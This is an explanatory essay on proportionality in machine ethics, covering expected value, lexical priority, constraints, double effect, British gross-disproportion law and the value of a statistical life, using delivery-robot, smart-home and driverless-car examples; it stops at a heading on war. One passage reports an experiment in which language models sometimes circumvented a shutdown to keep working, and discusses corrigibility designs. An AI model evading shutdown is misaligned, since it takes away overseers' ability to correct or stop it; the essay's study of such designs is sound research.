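# Proportionality in autonomous systems: large costs for small or improbable ethical gains, and the driverless-car crash dilemma

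## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars and the software that runs a building's lights. Some of their choices affect whether people get hurt. Machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and philosophy, studies how such machines can take moral considerations into account. Within that field, proportionality concerns how much those considerations should count against everything else the machine is meant to do.

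The topic comes down to three questions.

1. How much cost should a system accept for an ethical gain that is small, or that will probably never come about?
2. How should it choose when several good outcomes are possible and it can bring about only one?
3. Whom should a self-driving car protect when it cannot protect everyone?

The need to choose among good outcomes arises in robot experiments as well as in philosophers' examples. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment in which a small wheeled robot headed for a target while other robots, standing in for people, rolled towards a hole. The first robot could make a stand-in turn aside by driving at it. With one stand-in in danger, it succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, which stand-in moved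 first and whether the robot had time to reach both. Nothing in the description suggests that the robot had a principle for preferring one stand-in to the other.

A driverless car can face the same difficulty at speed in a crash dilemma, where it can no longer avoid all harm and its manoeuvre determines who bears it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, closer than the car's stopping distance. If the car brakes in its lane, it will probably hit her. If it swerves, it will probably hit a wall and put its passenger at risk instead. In the tunnel case, a standard version of the dilemma, the choice is between harming a child in the road and harming the passenger. Thought experiments of this kind usually make the outcomes certain, but a real car can only estimate how likely the pedestrian is to jump back, how well the bodywork will protect the passenger, and whether the shape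 on the camera is a person at all. A human driver would mostly just react, whereas the car follows software that its developers wrote long before, with no particular pedestrian in mind.

### A delivery run and a possible bruise

A simpler case, with invented figures, is better for defining the terms. A company's robot is about to carry a load across town. Its software estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the robot will bump into someone on the way and leave a bruise. Cancelling the run would remove that chance but cost 10,000 dollars. Should the robot cancel?

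The cost is what the system gives up for an ethical gain. Here it is money, but it could be time, the task, the robot's own hardware or another person's interests. If the load is medicine, a patient's health is part of the cost. The ethical gain is the harm prevented or duty met by choosing one action over another. If a courier would take the load instead, with the same one-in-a-million chance of bruising someone, cancelling the run produces no ethical gain.

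Probability here means how strongly the evidence supports an outcome. The run will either bruise someone or not, but the robot cannot tell which in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows why decisions must still be based on the evidence, using a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe A, although she is certain that one of the other two would do better. So "pick whatever is most likely to be best" is the wrong rule, because it ignores how bad the failures would be.

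Expected value brings it in: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. B and C then come to 0 each, and A to 90. (A death surely deserves a far larger negative number, which would only widen the gap.)

To do the same for the delivery robot, someone has to measure a bruise and 10,000 dollars in the same units. Suppose, again for illustration, that preventing a bruise is worth 500 dollars. Cancelling then has an expected gain of 500 dollars times one in a million, or a twentieth of a cent, and its cost is twenty million times as large. The 500 dollars per bruise is a trade-off rate, the amount of cost accepted for one unit of ethical gain. The exact rate hardly matters in this example, because expected value favours the delivery at any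 rate below ten billion dollars per bruise.

Thoma (2022) challenges the use of expected value in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, with the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, so the expected number of lives saved is 1.5. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral. Her case is stronger if the chance of saving three drops to 34%, which still gives the gamble a slightly higher expected value, at 1.02 lives.

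A small gain also differs from an improbable one. Preventing a certain bruise is a small gain, while preventing a death that would happen once in a million runs is an improbable one. If a bruise counts for 500 dollars and a death for ten million (illustrative again), the certain bruise is worth 500 dollars to prevent and the remote death ten, yet the death seems harder to dismiss. To disregard the bruise, one has to argue that a harm can be too slight to matter; to disregard the death, that a risk can be too remote. The second argument gets harder to make as the runs add up, since a million runs without the precaution would lead to about one death on average. The delivery robot's bruise is both slight and remote, so any rule that cancels the run needs a very good defence.

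Proportionality can also fail in the other direction. If the same robot were set to put delivery times above everything else, it might not take a one-dollar detour around a person lying unconscious on the pavement. It would then allow serious harm to save a dollar, and a correction for excessive caution should not produce that result.

### Rankings and prohibitions

Some designs have no trade-off rate. Under lexical priority, any difference on the first consideration outweighs every difference on the second, just as alphabetical order compares words by their second letters only when their first letters match. If avoiding bruises has lexical priority over money, the robot cancels the run whether that costs 10,000 dollars or ten trillion. Money counts only between options that carry exactly the same risk of a bruise. Asimov's First Law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or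 let one come to harm, has lexical priority over obeying orders and the robot's own survival.

A ranking can have more than two levels, and the task can be placed at any of them. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) describes a robot that carries blood around a hospital and sometimes finds people in its way. Its goal is to arrive without delay. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, such as sounding its horn near the operating theatre, and its second is never to annoy anyone. A setting called the morality level determines where the goal ranks among these values. Lowering the level, perhaps because surgeons are waiting for the blood, changes the robot's plan, but the paper allows only levels that rank avoiding danger above the delivery. The robot's plan can therefore reflect urgency without anyone specifying how many minutes of delay a given annoyance is worth.

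A constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of action even when the action would have better results. If the delivery robot has the constraint "never push a person", it may not push and bruise one bystander to keep two others from being bruised. A robot that merely ranked preventing bruises above saving money would push him, because one bruise is fewer than two. Constraints are hard to apply under risk, because almost any action might break one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is plainly permissible even though it carries some risk of killing a pedestrian.

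A constraint can also make a system accept grave harm to avoid a trivial loss. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that could switch on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Its model assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they consume resources, and 10 to people's safety. If a fire broke out in the dark, turning on the lights and getting everyone out would therefore score 9. But the program followed the doctrine of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program treated the resource consumption as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. The values were in reasonable proportion, but the prohibition applied regardless of them.

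### Built safe, or built to reason about ethics

Many machines protect people without weighing one consideration against another. James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* calls them implicit ethical agents, because their designers built in safeguards that work like reflexes. A cash machine checks the balance before it pays out, and an aircraft's alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information in many kinds of situation and works out what to do when principles conflict. Moor's other two kinds are ethical impact agents and full ethical agents. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions happen to do good or harm, and even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. Full ethical agents have consciousness and free will, as normal adult humans do.

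A delivery robot with soft bumpers and a walking-pace speed limit is an implicit ethical agent. It becomes an explicit one if it predicts the consequences of going and of cancelling, and weighs the possible bruise against the 10,000 dollars.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the argument, allowed that in some cases the difference may be only a matter of degree. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, draw the line slightly differently: an explicit agent assesses the moral qualities of its options, while an implicit one relies on an additional mechanism to find and remove the wrong options. The robot that steered stand-ins away from the hole had such a mechanism, but the mechanism scored the harm in each option, so the robot could arguably go in either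 class. For proportionality, the useful test is whether the machine compares ethical gain with cost while it runs. If it does not, the designer has already made the comparison, perhaps without noticing. For example, a designer who sets a walking-pace limit accepts some amount of delivery delay for each bruise avoided, even if nobody has calculated that amount.

### What the designer has to settle beforehand

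A dispatcher could decide about the delivery run by looking at the street and thinking about the customer, without saying what a bruise is worth in dollars. A program needs that figure, or a ranking or prohibition that serves the same purpose. In the standard approach, as Thoma describes it, designers specify an objective function, a formula that scores how well the machine is meeting its goals, and then program or train the machine to maximise the expected score. For a self-driving car, the formula has to cover speed, fuel and harm, and how much of one to give up for another. In describing their language for programming rescue robots, Dennis and colleagues say they assume somebody else has already decided the ethical priorities.

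Moor suggests that the designer may not have to spell all this out. Even if no algorithm can tell us exactly what to do in every situation, he argues, people still act ethically, and a robot might have an equivalent of whatever procedure they use. That may be right about reaching acceptable decisions, but a machine that learned from human judgements would still have a trade-off rate, and that rate would come from whoever chose the judgements. Dennis and Fisher likewise hold the developer or deployer responsible for making sure that explicitly ethical systems reason soundly, because these systems are not full moral agents.

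Designers also face a different decision from the driver they replace. A driver in danger has little time to think, and others will often excuse a bad choice. Thoma points out that designers have time to reflect, must be explicit, and decide many cases at once. In one of her examples, a car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a collision that kills two people in another car. A single driver might reasonably stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such encounters, the expected number of deaths is 300 if the car stays in its lane and 200 if it changes lanes. The delivery company is in the same position as the designers. Over a million runs, a policy of cancelling would cost it ten billion dollars and prevent, on average, one bruise.

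Letting users make the decision only partly helps. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) presents a system in which each user ranks ethical dispositions in a profile and the robot acts on that ranking. Its authors warn that designers may unconsciously embed their own beliefs when they choose which dispositions to offer.

A designer also cannot easily check the result, because there is no agreed standard for evaluating a machine's ethical competence, according to Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan. The smart home example suggests that approval from the people affected is not enough either. Dennis and Fisher note that its model looked straightforward and that many people would have missed the flaw. Even once they knew of the flaw, the developers could not agree on a satisfactory repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating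 the consumption as a by-product of the lights being on, which would remove it from the causal chain that leads people to safety.

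## Machines that rank ethics above every cost

A designer who cannot say what a bruise is worth in dollars can avoid the question by giving ethics lexical priority, so that cost only breaks ties. Let h be the expected harm of an option and c its cost. Option A beats option B if

h(A) < h(B), or h(A) = h(B) and c(A) < c(B).

For the delivery robot, cancelling the run has h = 0 and c = $10,000, while going ahead has h = one-millionth of a bruise and c = 0. Cancelling has the lower h, so the robot cancels without comparing costs. It would do the same for any harm above zero, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a much fainter bruise. Since a robot on a public street always has some chance of bumping into someone, it cancels every run.

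A weighted sum favors spending 10,000 dollars to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a bruise only if the price of a bruise is above ten billion dollars (10,000 dollars divided by one in a million). If the chance falls to one in a billion, the price has to exceed ten trillion dollars. The required price rises without limit as the chance shrinks, so no finite price reproduces the ranking of ethics above cost in every case.

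*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this to continuity, an axiom that the standard theory of expected value relies on. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a delivery that bruises no one, B is a cancelled delivery, and C is a delivery that bruises someone. For a robot with lexical priority, no such gamble exists. Any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B.

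Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity between safe and unsafe outcomes with an axiom they call "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. They prove that a machine with such preferences needs two numbers for each option, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if it does. In their example, a robot's shortest path crosses an unsafe area. A robot that is only penalized for risk cuts through part of the area to save distance, while one that follows Safety First goes all the way round.

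### Ranked robots

Asimov's First Law, the best-known ranking of this kind, includes a ban on letting a human come to harm "through inaction". Without that clause, the delivery robot could satisfy the law by staying in its garage. The clause requires it to prevent any harm it can, however slight, before it obeys any order. It has to stop for anyone with an untied shoelace, so on a busy street it may never deliver anything. If the load is medicine, cancelling the delivery may also break the law, because a patient may come to harm while the robot does nothing. The law provides no way to compare the patient's harm with the bruise a passer-by might get from tripping.

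Dennis and Fisher describe a test in which a program applied Asimov's laws to a robot working near a person and some dangerous objects. The robot could intercept the person on the way to danger. The program ranked the robot's possible moves first by how far each would keep the person from danger, then by the robot's orders, then by the robot's survival. If this ranking is taken literally, a move that keeps the person slightly further from danger wins even if it destroys the robot. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the laws have obvious shortcomings.

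The experiment with stand-ins heading for a hole led to a similar program in 2015. Dennis and colleagues wrote a version that filters the robot's possible actions in steps:

1. Predict what each action would lead to, and score the outcomes by severity.
2. Add up the scores for humans, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
3. Among those, keep the actions that are best for the robot.
4. Take whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

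The designers of the original experiment had suggested scores of 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. Suppose the robot can stay out of the hole only by bumping into a person. The bump scores 4 for the person and the robot's fall scores 0 for the person, so the program discards the bump at step 2, before it takes the robot's score into account. Dennis and colleagues admit that their language cannot let a very bad outcome for the robot outweigh a mild one for a human. They give the example of a robot that moves "too close" to someone to escape its own destruction, which they think may be acceptable. The original robot had no explicit ranking and instead added up weighted scores, but its designers had chosen weights that produced the same behaviour.

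The hospital robot in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* can clear people from its path by asking them to move, which makes it late, or by sounding its air horn, which gets it there on time but annoys them. At morality level 3, avoiding annoyance ranks above punctual delivery, so the robot asks and waits. At level 2, punctual delivery ranks higher, so it uses the horn, except near the operating theatre, where it still asks because the horn would be dangerous.

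Neither level takes account of degree, because the robot's model records only whether a delivery is late and whether people are annoyed. At level 3 the robot would accept an hour's delay to avoid annoying one person, and at level 2 it would annoy everyone in a corridor to avoid a one-minute delay. The system's designers acknowledge that it works less well with values that come in degrees.

### Learning to put ethics first

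In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer can give it separate rewards for ethical conduct and for the task, and have it maximise the ethical reward first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms that do this and prove that they arrive at the best policy under that ranking. However, Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods had various problems in practice, including agents that could not reach their goal.

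Another approach adds the two rewards together, but gives the ethical one enough weight that the ethical policy earns the highest total. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies an algorithm that finds the smallest such weight. Its simulated agent has an errand to run, but should not push people and should rescue anyone who is drowning. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent began from its usual starting point, but covering every situation it could be in required a weight of 3.56. The hardest case was turning back for a rescue when the errand was almost finished.

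These weights work like the ten billion dollars per bruise. They are just high enough to outweigh the rewards available in one particular world, and could be too low for a more valuable errand. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise accept that a single combined reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, but a street is neither known nor fixed.

The weighted agent did better in one respect than an agent that strictly ranked its duties. It learned that it could reach a drowning person in time without rushing off at once. But an agent with lexical priority can also avoid needless rushing if it ranks whole plans and their results. Two plans that both save the person then tie on the first comparison, so the agent chooses the one that sacrifices less of its lower-ranked aims.

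### The case for a ranking

A ranking is easy to check. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to try all combinations of four outcomes across four actions. They proved, for example, that the program selects an action that lets a person fall into the hole only if every other action would also let a person fall in.

Explanations are also short. A single value, or a set of values at the same rank, always explains why the hospital robot prefers one plan to another, and nobody has to justify a numerical weight for annoyance.

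Such proofs show that a program follows its ranking, but Dennis and Fisher point out that they do not show that the ranking is right. The smart home that would not evacuate followed its rules correctly. A correct program can also produce bad results. When Dennis and colleagues simulated the hole experiment on a five-by-five grid, one of the two stand-ins had about a 72% chance of falling in. The program considered only one action at a time. The robot's first move took it to the corner nearest its goal, and from there the hole was often between it and the stand-in.

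A ranking also prevents many small rewards from adding up to a reason for misconduct. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use this point to defend lexical priority for shutdown instructions. ("Non-Archimedean" means that one value can be infinitely larger than another.) They cite an experiment by Schlatter and others in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented the shutdown and continued with the tasks.

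A designer might try to prevent this by adding a bonus for complying to the value of the work. If a task is worth at most 10, for example, a bonus of 11 is enough, but it is too small if two tasks worth 20 together remain. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, which has no fixed limit. An infinite bonus would not help, because infinity plus 5 is no greater than infinity plus 3, so good and bad work would score the same. A machine that ranks compliance above work complies first and then does the best work it can, however many tasks there are.

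Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to get the same protection from finite weights. ("Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown by people.) From largest to smallest, the weights apply to deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between them are wide enough to keep the task reward from outweighing the rest, but only because Nayebi caps that reward. Finite weights also allow trade-offs when the risk is small. If an action has only a tiny chance of a breach, the expected penalty is tiny too, and in general a task reward can outweigh it.

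A strict ranking works better when its first priority is obeying shutdown commands than when it is avoiding bruises. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a shutdown command is relatively clear and that designers can model its consequences. The machine either complies or does not, so until somebody asks it to stop, its ordinary options all tie on the first priority and the task decides between them. Two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk of bruising someone, so a rule against bruises leaves almost no ties for the task to break. Benavoli and colleagues concede that a strict reading of "do not kill" might keep a robot from driving at all. The shutdown rule would have the same problem if the machine counted the tiny chance that each movement would damage its off switch.

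Obeying can also cause harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the requirement only in specified circumstances, since the desirable behaviour may vary between them. For example, a robot carrying a patient downstairs should probably not stop immediately when someone presses the button. Benavoli and colleagues would prepare the surroundings for such cases, so that an autopilot can hand over to a qualified pilot and a machine with no human operator can go into a fail-safe state. This is a reasonable answer for shutdown, because the preparation lets the machine obey with little harm. Nobody can do the same for the delivery robot, which can remove every chance of a bruise only if it stops delivering.

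### Finer ranks and allowances

Ranking harms by severity is an obvious repair, but it doesn't stop the delivery robot from cancelling a run over a tiny risk. Dennis and Fisher did something similar for an uncrewed aircraft by ordering ethical principles. Suppose the robot ranks deaths first, then serious injuries, then money, then bruises. A possible bruise no longer stops the run, but the robot still cancels because the run carries some chance of a death, perhaps one in a trillion. And if two options carry equal risks of death and serious injury, the robot would bruise a thousand people to save a cent.

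Extra ranks also create disproportion between different harms. This robot would accept a thousand certain broken legs to cut the chance of a death by one in a trillion. The 2015 program avoids this by adding up scores within a rank, which lets it trade one harm against another. With the suggested scores, one fall into the hole counts as much as two and a half collisions.

The designer could instead allow some slack, so that small differences in risk count as ties. Suppose three routes have bruise risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a million and cost 30, 20 and 10 dollars. The robot keeps every route whose risk is within 1.5 in a million of the safest, then takes the cheapest. It keeps the first two and takes the 20-dollar route. If roadworks now close the 30-dollar route, which it was not going to use anyway, the 10-dollar route comes within the slack and the robot switches to it. So the loss of an option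 it had rejected makes it accept more risk. And a route just outside the slack still loses, however much money it would save. (A risk threshold, which leaves small risks out of the decision altogether, is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.)

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested a rule that gives an agent credit for its points in an episode only if it stays within a set number of violations. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game. In one of their three set-ups, harmless creatures such as cows are easy food, and killing one is a violation.

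With an allowance of one, this agent averaged 1.04 violations in the worst tenth of its episodes. An agent with a fixed ethical weight and a similar average score had 2.20, because good episodes could make up for bad ones. A third method, which adjusted the penalty to keep the average number of violations within the limit, had 1.14. The methods looked the same on average score and average violations, and differed only in the bad episodes. The evidence comes from a single game, with three training runs per setting, but it supports the claim that ethics is harder to trade away for other goals when it is ranked above them than when it is given a weight.

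The allowance has its own drawbacks. Singh and colleagues deducted one point for each violation within it, deliberately less than the roughly 2.5 points that a killing earned, so the agent had a reason to use up the allowance. One killing beyond it then removed nearly all the agent's points for the episode, however many it had earned.

But for improbable harms, this rule is much milder than a true ranking. It scores each finished episode and then averages the scores, so a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the allowance lowers the average by about a millionth of the episode's points. If no bruises were allowed and the run was worth 10,000 dollars, the delivery robot would value the risk at about a cent and make the run. However, the penalty for a bruise is then the value of the run, so a robot with a cheap load has less reason to avoid hurting people than one with an expensive load. The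 designer can correct this by adding a fixed penalty for every violation, as Singh and colleagues do, but someone then has to decide what a bruise is worth.

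## Weighing a small gain against a large cost

A designer who has put a price on a bruise can let the robot compare cost with ethical gain directly. Let C be the cost of a precaution, V the value of preventing the harm, and p the probability of the harm, assuming that the precaution removes it completely. The robot takes the precaution if

C ≤ p × V.

For the delivery run, C is 10,000 dollars and p is one in a million. Even if a bruise is valued at 1,000 dollars, twice the figure used so far, p × V is a tenth of a cent, far less than C, so the robot makes the delivery.

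Dividing C by V gives the break-even probability, the risk at which the precaution is just worth its cost. If preventing a death is worth 10 million dollars, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. If the real risk is half that, 1 in 2,000, the robot goes out under the rule. Over 2,000 such runs, the company saves 20 million dollars and, on average, kills one person.

Hardly anyone would tolerate such a company. But cancelling is the most expensive precaution, and the rule produces sensible decisions only if the robot also looks for cheaper ones. At a risk of 1 in 2,000, a detour that removes the danger is worth taking if it costs no more than 5,000 dollars.

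The rule also implies that the robot should make the run even if it is certain to bruise someone, because a 1,000-dollar bruise costs less than a 10,000-dollar cancellation. Someone might object that a company has no right to hurt a passer-by whenever it can afford to. Putting a higher price on bruises would not answer this objection, which is an argument for a constraint.

### Gross disproportion

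British safety law gives safety more weight than money. Under its test of gross disproportion, an employer may refuse a precaution only if the cost far exceeds the benefit. As a formula, the employer must take the precaution unless

C > k × p × V,

where k is a number above 1. If k is 10, the break-even probability for a death falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The bruise still has almost no effect on the decision. Its expected gain now counts as one cent, and k would have to reach ten million before the robot cancelled the run.

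The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its guidance on two of the judgments. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and held that the mine's owner could refuse the work only by showing that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker held that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

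HSE's staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, updated in 2023, treats this as a presumption in favour of the precaution. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". In the guide's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

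Nobody has fixed the value of k for cases in between. HSE has no formula for it and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures it submitted to a public inquiry in 1987: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A program that followed this guidance would need a k that rises with the risk, and its designer would have to decide how steeply. The delivery robot poses a low risk to the public, so its k would be nearer 2 than 10.

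HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding in any year. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Removing the risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300 at HSE's 2003 prices, and the slight injuries account for £15 of that. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times this benefit, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000.

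The same arithmetic makes the example of the 150 deaths less obvious. At the checklist's figure of £1,336,800 per death, they come to about £200 million. But if that explosion were as unlikely as the one at the chemical plant, preventing it would be worth only about £50,000, and spending £1 million would be twenty times the benefit. With a factor of 10, the spending is proportionate only if the chance of an explosion is at least about 1 in 2,000 over the life of the plant. HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, which might justify a higher factor. Even so, someone judging a disaster intuitively by its size can easily leave out its probability, which a program has to include.

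Taken literally, the guidance can also require poor value for money when several precautions are available. HSE compares each one with the present situation and expects the employer to choose the one that leaves the least risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose that removing all the risk on a robot's route is worth 200 dollars. A soft bumper costs 100 dollars and removes 90% of the risk, while a human escort costs 1,000 dollars and removes all of it. With k at 10, the limit for the escort is 2,000 dollars, so the company must provide the escort. It spends 900 dollars more than it would on the bumper, for 20 dollars' worth of extra safety. A program that maximised ten times the benefit minus the cost would choose the bumper.

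The factor k is meant for weighing money against safety. If the robot is carrying medicine, cancelling the run protects a passer-by but puts a patient at risk, and multiplying only the passer-by's risk by ten would favour her for no reason. HSE has separate rules for such transfers of risk. If a precaution shifts part of the same hazard onto other people, the employer subtracts their added risk from the benefit. If the precaution creates a different hazard that, even with proper controls, is greater than the original one, the employer should not introduce the precaution.

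A large company cannot avoid a precaution by citing the total cost of applying it to everything it owns. ORR, the British rail regulator, tells companies to compare the cost of protecting one piece of equipment with the harm that piece could do, however many similar pieces they own. The owner of 10,000 delivery robots therefore cannot reject a cheap bumper by arguing that fitting one to every robot would cost millions.

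HSE also restricts what a cost-benefit analysis can justify. An employer cannot use one to defend an intolerable risk or avoid a statutory duty, and can replace established good practice only with something at least as effective. Such limits would partly answer the objection to the company that knowingly bruises people, but only if someone has listed the conduct they rule out.

### What the official price of a life measures

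Ten million dollars per death is close to the figure American officials use. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the break-even probability for the 10,000-dollar run is 1 in 1,420, or 1 in 14,200 if k is 10.

Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* stresses that the figure does not value life as such. If a woman would pay $1,000 to lower her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000, her figure is $10 million. Ten thousand people like her would together pay $10 million for a measure that prevents, on average, one death among them.

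The department relies on studies of how much more employers pay for riskier jobs. In 2013 it averaged the estimates from nine of these studies and got 9.1 million dollars. It had excluded two other estimates, of about 22 million and 36 million, as implausibly high. Later figures adjust that average for prices and incomes. The method assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, which they may not. Workers have also accepted the danger in return for pay, whereas a pedestrian gets nothing from a delivery company for sharing the pavement with its robot. That difference is one reason to set k above 1 for harm to bystanders.

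The figure applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay the proportional 5 million to avoid a 1-in-2 risk, and the department says a constant value is not appropriate for substantially larger risks. A pedestrian in a crash dilemma may well face an even chance of death, so a car that multiplied 14.2 million dollars by one half would be applying the figure to too large a risk. A designer choosing a policy for millions of trips has better grounds to use the figure, because the policy changes each pedestrian's yearly risk only slightly.

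The department uses the same value for everyone, regardless of age or income. This is partly a policy choice, since researchers do estimate separate values for different groups. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, proposed doubling the value for children, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a comment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that the approach has no sound rationale.

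Official prices for minor injuries vary much more. HSE's 2003 list puts minor cuts and bruises at £300, so 4,456 of them equal one death. An American table, *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, puts the least serious class of injury at $17,500, or 0.0028 of a death, so about 360 equal one death. The two classes may cover slightly different injuries, but that hardly explains a twelvefold difference. The delivery robot could go ahead under either price. But the choice of table could determine whether a robot accepts a small chance of killing someone to avoid a large chance of bruising someone.

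### Double effect as a program

The doctrine of double effect combines a cost-benefit test with several constraints. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a version that a computer can apply. An action with both good and bad effects is permissible only if it meets these conditions:

1. The action is not of a forbidden kind.
2. Its net benefit is greater than a set positive amount, γ (gamma).
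3. The agent intends a good effect and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left the last condition out of the program, because it requires difficult reasoning about how things might have been otherwise.

Condition 1 can rule out an act before any weighing begins. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that looks after an elderly man called Frank. The robot could get him to exercise by falsely telling him that its owners will decommission it if he does not stay healthy. If lying is a forbidden kind of act, the robot may not do this, however much Frank's health would improve.

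Condition 2 is the proportionality clause. In it, γ is a fixed margin between benefit and harm, whereas k multiplies the benefit. If γ is 5, an action that does 6 units of good and 2 of harm fails because the margin is only 4, but one that does 1,006 units of good and 1,000 of harm passes. A fixed margin is therefore strict at low stakes but makes almost no difference at high stakes. A designer who wants benefits to exceed harms by the same proportion at every scale needs a minimum ratio of benefit to harm instead.

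Dennis and Fisher gave their smart home a version of the proportionality clause that requires only a net benefit above zero. The home's plan for a fire at night scored 9 (10 for people's safety, minus 1 for the lights), so it passed this clause easily and failed only the rule about means.

The program identifies a means by changing one fact in the model and working out what follows. If the lights are off, nobody can see, so nobody gets out and nobody is safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of people's safety, and because it has a negative value, the program rules out the plan. By day people can see without the lights, so this reason for ruling out the plan doesn't apply. At night, the program would forbid the evacuation even if the lights being on had a value of minus a thousandth of a unit and safety had a value of a million.

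Dennis and Fisher now favour a remedy that treats the consumption as a by-product, which moves the −1 from the lights to the resources they use. If the program then tests the case where the lights use no resources, the lights are still on in the model, so people still see and get out. The plan therefore passes condition 4 with the same score.

The repair depends on how the designer models the chain of causes. Real lamps need electricity to shine, and if the designer added that fact to the model, the consumption would return to the start of the chain and the house would again fail to evacuate. The repair might also fail under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for a means, which removes everything that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the model describes that effect as "the lights use power", the test removes the lights too, and people can no longer see. Govindarajulu and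 Bringsjord acknowledge that their test is far from perfect.

The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print lists the lights being on as an intended result. Since that has a negative value, the plan also breaks the rule against intending anything bad. Separating out the consumption fixes this too. But the program also requires at least one intended result with a positive value, and the model gives no value to the evacuation's only intended result, that people leave the house. The designer would have to add their safety as an intended result.

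Judging actions one at a time would not help either. Turning on the lights scores −1 on its own, and attempting an evacuation in the dark achieves nothing, so the two actions do good only together. Krarup and colleagues similarly prefer to evaluate whole plans because single decisions may not make sense out of context.

A narrower prohibition would deal with the smart home more directly. The rule against bad means is most persuasive when the means is a person, as when a robot pushes one bystander to protect two others, whereas using a light bulb wrongs nobody. If condition 4 covered only harm to people, the wasted electricity would count only under condition 2, where it is outweighed 10 to 1. The designer would still need to test the narrower rule. Dennis and Fisher tried to show with a model checker that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night, and such a check can expose a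 flaw that people miss when they read the rules.

### Excessive harm in war

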